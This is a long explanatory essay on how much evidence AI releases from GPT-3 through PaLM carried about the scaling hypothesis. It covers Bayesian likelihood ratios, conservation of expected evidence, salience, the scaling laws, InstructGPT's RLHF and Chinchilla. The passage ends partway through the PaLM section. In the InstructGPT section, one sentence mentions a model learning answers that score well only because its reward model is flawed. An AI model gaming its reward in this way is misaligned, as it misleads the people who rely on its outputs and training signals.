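# How much new evidence GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 carried, and how much of the reaction to them was salience

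## What it means for an AI release to carry new evidence

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2020, releases of these models by companies such as OpenAI have changed what many people expect from AI over the coming decades. These changes in expectations have not closely matched the technical advances. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, changed more minds than any earlier release, although its makers said it was hardly more capable than models that developers had been able to use for almost a year (Heaven 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). People may have been catching up with evidence they had missed, or they may have been reacting to how real the technology felt once they had tried it themselves. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of how much a release should change a belief,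 which probability theory provides.

Developers build a language model in a long and expensive stage called pre-training, in which a computer processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Companies often sell software developers access to a model before they offer the general public anything. These customers use an application programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends text to the model and gets text back. So a model can be on sale for a year, with published scores, while hardly anyone outside the industry has tried it.

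### Evidence as a ratio

Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, compete, and someone then observes E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H1 after the observation as P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E), where P(E | H1) means the probability of E if H1 is true. The same formula holds for H2. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

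P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. An observation three times as probable under H1 turns odds of 1 to 3 on H1 into even odds. An observation that was equally improbable under both hypotheses has a ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's odds, however surprising it is.

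The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, a ratio of 8 is three bits, and a ratio of 1.1 is about 0.14 of a bit. Evidence from successive releases can be added up in bits, whereas the ratios have to be multiplied.

Every release from GPT-3 in 2020 to the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 can be judged against the same two hypotheses. The scaling hypothesis is that scaling up these methods, with bigger models, more data and more computing power, leads to AI with broad, economically important ability within one or two decades of 2020. The plateau hypothesis is that the same methods level off well short of that. Counting from 2020 keeps the claims fixed as evidence comes in. The two hypotheses don't cover every possibility, since broad ability might arrive by some quite different method, or in sixty years. They also don't address whether the outcome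 would be good. The percentages below treat the two hypotheses as the only possibilities.

The ratio compares how probable the observation was under each hypothesis, given what was public on the day, so how AI turned out afterwards should not affect it.

### Two readers

The phrase "given what was public" matters because a release's likelihood ratio depends on what was already known. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), a statistics paper about testing hypotheses while data keep arriving, gives the updating rule in a form that suits a series of releases. The odds after the next observation are the current odds times a likelihood ratio, and both probabilities in that ratio are conditional on everything observed so far.

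The range runs between two hypothetical people, an informed reader who had read the published papers and tried the available models before the release, and a newcomer who first encounters this kind of AI in the release. A hypothetical example is a chatbot that can write a passable essay and correct a short computer program, released when models with much the same abilities have been on sale to developers for some time.

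| | Newcomer | Informed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of scaling to plateau, before | 1 to 4 (20%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Chance of such a chatbot by now, if scaling is right | 40% | 95% |
| Chance of such a chatbot by now, if plateau is right | 5% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.06 |
| Bits | 3 | 0.08 |
| Odds after | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2.1 to 1 (68%) |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The informed reader may well have started at 1 to 4 too, and reached 2 to 1 through three earlier results, each of which doubled the odds. The newcomer learned of all three at once. A jump from 20% to 67% is therefore exactly right for the newcomer, no matter how late it comes. If an informed reader made the same jump, something other than the chatbot's abilities would have to explain it.

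Most people are somewhere in between, and you can't reliably tell where from their job titles. A computer science professor who worked on robot arms and had never tried a language model was closer to the newcomer than a teenager who had spent a year playing with the API was.

### What a belief can be expected to do

The informed reader in the table still moved by a point, because an expected result carries some evidence if it might have failed to appear. Suppose the reader gives the scaling and plateau hypotheses even odds, and thinks the next model has a 95% chance of being clearly better if the scaling hypothesis is right and a 75% chance if the plateau hypothesis is right. The overall chance of improvement is then 85%. If the model is clearly better, the likelihood ratio is 95 to 75, or 1.27, and the reader's confidence in the scaling hypothesis rises from 50% to 56%. If it is not, the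 ratio is 5 to 25, and that confidence falls to 17%. Weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, the average confidence is 50%, where the reader began.

It always comes out this way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule in a couple of lines. The probability of H is the probability of H together with E, plus the probability of H without E, and so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

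A person's present belief has to equal the average of their possible future beliefs, each weighted by its probability. If they will probably become slightly more confident, there must also be a small chance that they will become much less confident.

People can still reasonably predict which way they will change their mind, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming surer still. The remaining 1% chance of dropping to zero keeps their expected confidence at 99%.

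The identity also limits how much an expected result can raise a belief. H together with E cannot be more probable than H by itself, so P(H | E) can never exceed P(H) / P(E). If a reader gave a result a 90% chance beforehand, seeing it can raise any belief by at most a ninth, for example from 20% to about 22%. This limit is a useful check on anyone who said both that a new model was on trend and that it had greatly changed their beliefs.

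Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Today's probability of catastrophe must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who says 10% today, but expects GPT-6 to be scary smart and would say 50% on seeing it, is being inconsistent, though the arithmetic doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Carlsmith mostly sides with the later self, who has more data, but he also notes that someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely on boarding, and should not adopt that estimate in advance. Much of the disagreement over the reactions of 2023 is about whether people were responding to new data or, like the person with the phobia, to seeing what they feared up close.

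A tighter limit applies to small beliefs. Nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that a belief of theirs will ever grow x-fold. If the present belief is p, and q is the chance that it will be at least x times p on some later date, then the average future belief is at least q × xp, because beliefs cannot go below zero. That average equals p, so q × xp is at most p, and q is at most 1/x.

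The word "ever" requires one more step, because a belief might reach xp and fall again before the date arrives. If we freeze the belief when it first reaches xp, it still averages p, so the same argument applies. A quantity that always equals the average of its later values is called a martingale. The chance that a martingale that cannot go negative ever reaches a threshold is at most its starting value divided by the threshold, which here is p/xp, or 1/x. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) gives the general theorem, which goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis.

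Someone who gives a claim a 2% probability should expect at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever raising it to 20%. By the same limit, someone at 98% should expect at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever falling to 80%.

Applying this to actual people takes some care, because one-in-ten events do happen. When thousands of people jump after the same release, they have shared one surprise, and we shouldn't count it as thousands of separate breaches. Carlsmith adds that an old estimate may just have been bad, in which case it is better to drop it than to move away from it gradually for the sake of consistency. Repeated jumps are harder to excuse. By the person's own initial estimate, three doublings in a row, from 5% to 40%, had at most a 1-in-8 chance of happening.

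A related rule applies to beliefs that go up and down. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). They prove that for someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. A person at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so the squared changes from then until the question is settled should add up to 0.16 on average. A single swing from 20% to 60% already adds 0.16. Someone who is alarmed at every release and calm again a few months later is changing their beliefs more than the evidence can warrant.

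### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

People depart from these proportions in a fairly regular way. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a simple problem with two equally likely states and one signal about which of them was true, and varied the strength of the signal over sixteen levels. People reacted too much when the likelihood ratio was below 1.5 and too little when it was above 2. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The same pattern appeared in more than five million transactions on a sports betting market and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index.

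The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data can be applied roughly to the table's two ratios for a chatbot. The newcomer would treat the ratio of 8 as if it were 4.6, and would stop at 54% instead of 67%. The informed reader would treat 1.06 as 1.10, which changes the resulting belief by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because participants in the experiments were in effect told how strong each signal was, and nobody is told this about a release. Still, this bias would make newcomers move too little, and it cannot produce a big leap in an informed reader, because evidence this weak has little effect even when its weight is doubled.

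### Salience

In psychology, a stimulus is salient when it attracts attention automatically and involuntarily. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022), a review of the research, identifies the main sources as contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to what one remembers, and prominence. A red jacket among black tuxedos, for example, catches the eye even of someone who isn't looking for it. People then give the salient thing too much weight and neglect the rest. Here we use the word slightly more broadly, to mean how strongly something draws attention and feels real, regardless of how much new evidence it contains. A release can therefore be very salient and also carry a lot of new evidence.

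For beliefs about the future, the most likely route is the one Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability*. People judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the consonants.

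Tversky and Kahneman suggested, without testing it, that when people can't recall any examples of an event because it has never happened, they try to imagine a story leading to it, and judge it very unlikely if they can't. A film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can supply such a story and make the war seem more probable afterwards. They also quoted a 1962 study of people who managed land on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood in recent experience as the worst worth preparing for. These managers underestimated the risk because they did not use the flood data they had, and a bad flood would have improved their estimates. So a salient event can make people overestimate a risk or correct their earlier neglect of it.

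Experiments have found that vividness affects persuasion less than one might guess. Nisbett and Ross's standard definition of vividness covers information that is emotionally interesting, concrete and close at hand. An early review of the laboratory work found a weak effect, if any. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, later pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found effects of 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who got the dull one. These estimates may be too high, since Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a null result without the figures behind it. The experiments also used messages about products or health, which are very different from an hour's conversation with a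 machine.

Huberman and Regev's *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001) concluded that public attention to a newspaper article had raised share prices although the article contained no genuinely new information. The paper studied EntreMed, a small biotechnology company with two experimental drugs that choked off the blood supply of tumours in mice. *Nature* published the result in November 1997, and newspapers, including the New York Times, reported it at the time. On Sunday, 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran the story again on its front page. EntreMed's shares had traded at $12 on the Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* (1998). Huberman and Regev found that the shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks and that other biotechnology shares rose too.

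"No genuinely new" is a little strong. *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the May article quoted the director of the National Cancer Institute, who had no higher priority than getting the drugs into human trials, and the Nobel laureate James Watson, who expected a cure for cancer within two years. Their opinions were evidence, but it is hard to believe they justified a fourfold overnight rise in the share price when the drugs had still only worked in mice.

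### Capability and adoption

Another detail in the same Los Angeles Times article matters more for AI. Before trading opened that Monday, investors on internet message boards were already predicting, correctly, that the story and its place on the front page would send the price up. The front page gave them new information about other investors, though not about tumours.

AI releases can also carry two kinds of evidence. Capability evidence is about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, while adoption evidence is about how many people will use AI and how much money and competition will follow. An informed reader could know every benchmark score of a model and have very little idea how many people would want it, so that reader may still learn a good deal from a release with nothing new in its capabilities. Adoption also bears on the scaling hypothesis, because the hypothesis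 includes a prediction about timing, and customers bring investment that buys the computing power for the next round of scaling. Adoption bears much less on whether the methods level off once the money has been spent.

Each release from GPT-3 onwards gets a rough likelihood ratio for the newcomer and another for the informed reader, with adoption evidence estimated separately where it makes a difference. These ratios are illustrative estimates for comparing the releases, not results from a survey or experiment. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1.2 leads to a probability of 55%, a ratio of 2 to 67% and a ratio of 5 to 83%. The estimates are too rough to support finer distinctions than these. A reader who finds a ratio implausible can try other values for the two probabilities behind it.

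## GPT-3 and the scaling laws, 2020

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published a formula for how much a language model improves when it is trained with more computing power. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which was over a hundred times the size of the largest model used to derive the formula. The formula still held, and GPT-3 also had abilities the formula could not have predicted. Within days, people who followed the field closely disagreed about whether any of this was news.

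### The power law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all modern language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers also varied the shape of the network and the amount of training text, which ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

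Each model's score was its loss on text it had not seen in training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

The shape of the network made little difference. What mattered was the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computing power, and the loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For computing power, divided in the best way between a bigger model and more training, the law is

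L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The exponents for parameters and text are 0.076 and 0.095.

Suppose a developer increases computing power from 1 petaflop/s-day to 100. Under the formula, the loss falls from 2.66 to 2.11, because 100^−0.050 is 0.79. The typical probability the model assigns to the right next token rises from 7% to 12%. Another hundredfold increase would reduce the remaining loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power, since 2^(1/0.050) is 2²⁰. The returns diminish steeply, but a developer can calculate them in advance. Kaplan and colleagues found no deviation from this trend over eight orders of magnitude of computing power.

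"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. With 100 times as much computing power, the best model would be about 29 times larger but would train on only about 3.5 times as much text. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines. DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022 with its Chinchilla results.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their law had to fail. The amount of text grows so slowly under this advice that the law for computing power eventually gives a lower loss than the law for text allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

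### Abilities and loss

The law does not predict which abilities appear at which loss. Loss is an average over every token, and a skill that people would notice at once may affect very few of them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" with one that always picks the right pronoun. Their average errors may differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the first model's mistakes.

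Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies are behind it. They also had no theory of why the law held, which made extrapolating from it riskier. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear.

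### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept almost the same design and trained seven smaller versions for comparison. The power law held over two more orders of magnitude of computation, with only slight deviations. This was a demanding test because GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, over a third of the amount at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail and well within the margin of error of that estimate.

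Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues used few-shot prompting instead. They put some solved examples, typically ten to a hundred, into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. A prompt for translation might contain several English sentences with their French versions, then one without. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a user can switch the model from translation to arithmetic by typing a different prompt. GPT-2 mostly couldn't perform tasks this way, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

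GPT-3 got every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included examples. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. Memorisation cannot explain much of this, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against a previous record of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently cited small gains on this test as a sign that making models bigger was the wrong path. Some of GPT-3's gain came from the examples in its prompt, which show that the answer is a single word, but it scored 76.2% without any examples.

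The results were uneven, however. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, although Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question. The test is part of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks on which GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and the best fine-tuned model 89.0. Brown and colleagues expected scaling up pure text prediction to "hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images.

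### The dispute

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning who had written a lot about GPT-2, responded with a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. GPT-2 had been a real advance, he argued, because it showed what very large transformers could do when people didn't know. By 2020 everyone knew, and GPT-3 was the same thing with a bigger number. It also lost to smaller fine-tuned models on most of the standard tests, and in his own work a few days spent preparing training data beat anything he could do without it.

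He also doubted that GPT-3 was learning much from its prompts. On his reading of the SuperGLUE graph, the first example helped and the rest added little. The arithmetic prompts contained fifty solved sums, and he asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. His best guess was that OpenAI thought the examples only indicated which of the model's existing skills to use.

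This is a fair objection, and Brown and colleagues listed the same uncertainty among the limitations of their work. Their word puzzles are some evidence against the objection. GPT-3 removed randomly inserted characters from a word 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with examples, and such puzzles are probably rare in ordinary text. But whether the objection is right matters less for the scaling and plateau hypotheses than for the theory of learning. If a bigger model has the skill and the prompt merely selects it, the skill still came from making the model bigger.

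Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same curves. He had expected the gains from size to run out by about 100 billion parameters, and they had not. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million in computing power, a lot for a machine learning project but very little for a government or a large company, so models a hundred or a thousand times larger were affordable. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt had also come with size, without anyone designing it.

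Branwen based his argument for expecting more on what a model has to learn to predict text. It can first lower its loss by learning which letters are common, then words, then grammar. After that, the remaining errors are in places where prediction requires keeping track of who is alive, knowing what happens to ice cream in a freezer, or working out how an argument will end. A model that predicted text as well as people do would need to have learned all of this. Branwen admitted that this had long struck him as a kind of magic trick, because it might have required an impossibly large amount of text or computing power. GPT-3 persuaded him that it did not.

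He wrongly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, apparently because he compared a figure in bits with one in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by about a quarter. This slightly helps his case, because the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

### How the predictions fared

In the comments under his post, nostalgebraist predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting as a practical tool. He also thought GPT-3's successors were unlikely to close the gap with fine-tuned models on several tests, including the one about word meanings. The second prediction soon looked doubtful, because another commenter reported that someone had closed half the gap on word meanings just by writing a better prompt for the same GPT-3. The first prediction failed, since most people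 now use language models by typing a request in plain words. He was right in one respect, because companies do fine-tune these models beforehand to follow instructions.

In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist stood by most of his criticism but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. His largest mistake was about adoption: he had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 through an API "blindsided" him. He had expected the loss to keep falling, so he was consistent in treating the confirmation of that as small news.

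He made a bolder prediction in *larger language models may disappoint you* in November 2021. He predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 proved this wrong, although their developers combined scale with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

Branwen was right that further scaling would be possible and useful. He also predicted that models would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He was less accurate about how developers would achieve this. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he expected parameter counts to stop growing for a while because Chinchilla had shown that existing models had been trained on too little text.

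He was also too pessimistic about other companies. In 2020 he thought an arms race unlikely, because Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware but did not believe in scaling. Two years later he reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and that Google and DeepMind had made scaling a priority.

### What was still open at the end of 2020

By December an informed reader could be confident that the loss had followed the curve up to GPT-3's size, and that a single model could do a wide range of tasks without separate training for each. Whether the curve would continue was much less clear. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down at only about three times GPT-3's computing power, so a supporter of scaling could not rule out that the next model would reach that point. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language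 Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 thought it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone. Several of them, though not all, were optimistic that the trend would hold for much larger models.

It was even harder to say how useful a lower loss would be. The scaling laws could not predict benchmark scores, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected them from the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper. People also disagreed about what the existing scores showed. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post listed eight tests on which performance had stayed low in smaller models and then risen quickly, and argued that other weak spots might improve in the same way. Nostalgebraist thought several of these jumps were indistinguishable from noise. He may well have been right about some of the small language tests, but not about arithmetic, where the score on two-digit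 sums roughly doubled and the margin of error, with 2,000 problems per task, was only a couple of points.

An ability that appears suddenly shows forecasters that failure at one model size does not imply failure at the next, but it does not show them which failures will disappear. Branwen noted in December that almost no researchers had said publicly what models with a trillion or more parameters would be able to do. In his own essay, he wrote that he didn't know what such models would learn.

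The remaining doubt was whether anyone would fund larger models. Branwen estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of $10 million to $100 million, and a funder would have to expect a return. On 26 October, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he found no comparable model from anyone else, not even one larger than Turing-NLG, the 17-billion-parameter model Microsoft had announced before GPT-3. OpenAI had begun to offer access to GPT-3, but a few months of limited API access gave little evidence of how large the market would be.

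### How much GPT-3 should have changed beliefs

The table gives rough, illustrative probabilities for what GPT-3 showed. The informed reader has already read Kaplan and colleagues and used GPT-2.

| Observation | If scaling is right | If plateau is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reader: the loss stays on the curve | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Informed reader: few-shot ability this broad, given that loss | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
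| Informed reader: both together | 45% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Newcomer: a program like GPT-3 by 2020 | 40% | 8% | 5 |

The ratio of 2 moves an informed reader from even odds to 67%. It is this high partly because nobody had tested the scaling law over that last hundredfold range of computing power, where it could have failed, even though critics accurately described GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2. Most of the ratio comes from the second row, because the scaling law covered only the loss. A reader who had been sure of the few-shot results in advance should have moved less, but hardly anyone had written down that prediction.

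Something like GPT-3 would very probably have appeared even if language models were going to become excellent at producing text and then level off, as the plateau hypothesis allows. The failure on word meanings and the doubts of GPT-3's own developers also fit that hypothesis reasonably well. These are reasons to keep the ratio at 2, though it may seem low to someone who had just seen GPT-3 write a news article. In the paper's experiment, people told its short articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

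For someone who read the scaling law paper in January, it perhaps multiplies the odds by another 1.2. The factor is small because earlier work had already found power laws in machine learning, and loss can fall smoothly while useful ability plateaus. The two papers together multiply the odds by about 2.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 71%. Adoption evidence adds almost nothing for 2020, since OpenAI had only begun to find customers and its rivals had not followed.

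One commenter on nostalgebraist's post went from about 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up further, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. The commenter's probability of being within five years of some sort of transformative AI rose from about 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.7. The first ratio should be larger, because GPT-3 tested that claim directly. The commenter did not consider either change large, but said GPT-3 had "changed my gut", having never quite believed deep down that scaling would keep working. This gut change is close to what salience means in this report, though the stated probabilities also moved by a reasonable amount.

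### A quiet release

The public hardly noticed the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI released with no blog post or press campaign. Branwen wrote at the time that it seemed to have sunk almost without a trace. He is not a neutral witness, because he clearly likes the story that everyone else missed it, but no rival model had appeared by late October, which supports his account of the industry. He later blamed the lack of attention partly on the distraction of COVID-19. The form of the release can't have helped either, since the paper was long, technical and full of benchmark tables, and at first nobody outside OpenAI could try the model.

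Opinion in the field shifted over the summer, when OpenAI gave a limited number of users API access and they began posting GPT-3's output. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, half a year after the scoffing, the paper had won a Best Paper award and researchers were saying they had seen it coming. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of general AI moved earlier after GPT-3, then partly back.

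The model had the same abilities in August as in May, but some of the shift was a response to new evidence. The API samples included poems, jokes and working computer code, which Branwen thought no one would have expected from the standard benchmark scores, so even an informed reader who had seen only the tables could learn something from them. The rest of the shift is harder to explain as a response to new evidence, since the falling loss, the arithmetic and the few-shot results had been public since May.

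## InstructGPT, PaLM and the other results of 2022 before ChatGPT

GPT-3 had left open whether the loss would keep falling and whether that would keep producing useful skills. Between January and June 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google published a series of results that bore on these questions. Most of them appeared as technical papers about models the public could not use, and few people outside the field heard of them.

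### InstructGPT

GPT-3 continues a text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, a leader of the OpenAI team that worked on this problem. If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with some further training, answers that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

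*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this further training, a form of instruction tuning, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, some written by the contractors and some by users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. For each of 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine answers and put them in order. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer the first:

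P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward answer to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. Ranking is an efficient way to collect these choices, because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

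The third step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The language model answered prompts from another set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can find answers that score well only because the reward model is flawed, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score for straying too far from the model produced by the first step. It also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text because tuning had made the model worse at several standard tests.

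The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. The contractors had also supplied the training data, which could have biased their judgements, so Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters who had not. Those raters' preferences were about the same. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, the tuned models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

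This doesn't mean that the small model knew more than GPT-3. Nearly half of the API prompts asked for a piece of text, such as a story, and a model that misunderstands such a request produces something useless however much it knows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the same explanation, describing tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. That fits nostalgebraist's guess in 2020 that prompts mostly select among a model's existing skills.

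On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made tuned models the default for its API's paying developers. The models had been in beta for more than a year, so an informed reader could already have tried them, and OpenAI had used the same training method on summaries in 2020. The new information was the measured size of the improvement. GPT-3's benchmark scores had understated how useful the model could be, which slightly favours the scaling hypothesis. However, a supporter of the plateau hypothesis had no reason to expect tuning to fail.

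### Chinchilla

In March DeepMind corrected the advice that most developers had followed since 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the third is the extra loss from training it on too little text. Making a model larger shrinks only the second term, so at some point extra computation is better used to train on more text.

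Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways and each time found that N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times as much computing power, the model should be about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about 29 times as large for the same increase.

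The disagreement arose mainly from how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, and the small adjustments at the end improve it noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of adjustments for all their models and took the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through, before the last improvements. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, which distorted the estimate of how much text a larger model needs. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

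DeepMind tested its formula with a model called Chinchilla. It used the same computing budget as for Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and trained it on over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from school to professional level, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

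The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. With D = 20N, the number of calculations is 120N², so GPT-3's training compute would have been better used on a model of about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to use.

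Chinchilla was mixed evidence about future progress. It showed that existing compute budgets could train better models without any new inventions. But a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens of text, about 67 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. People who expected a plateau could now give a more specific reason for it, which was that there might not be enough text.

### PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting and Minerva

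Google announced PaLM in April, days after the Chinchilla paper and too late to apply its findings. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. Its training therefore took roughly 29,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, eight times GPT-3's total and three times the level at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their law to break down. At this scale, a supporter of the plateau hypothesis had the most reason to expect the gains to fade.

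PaLM's average score on a collection of about 150 varied tasks kept rising with model size. Some tasks improved in large jumps that don't show in the average, as arithmetic had with GPT-3. On roughly a quarter of the tasks, the full model scored over ten percentage points higher than one would have projected from Google's two smaller versions. With so many tasks, some of these jumps are bound to be noise, but probably not all of them.

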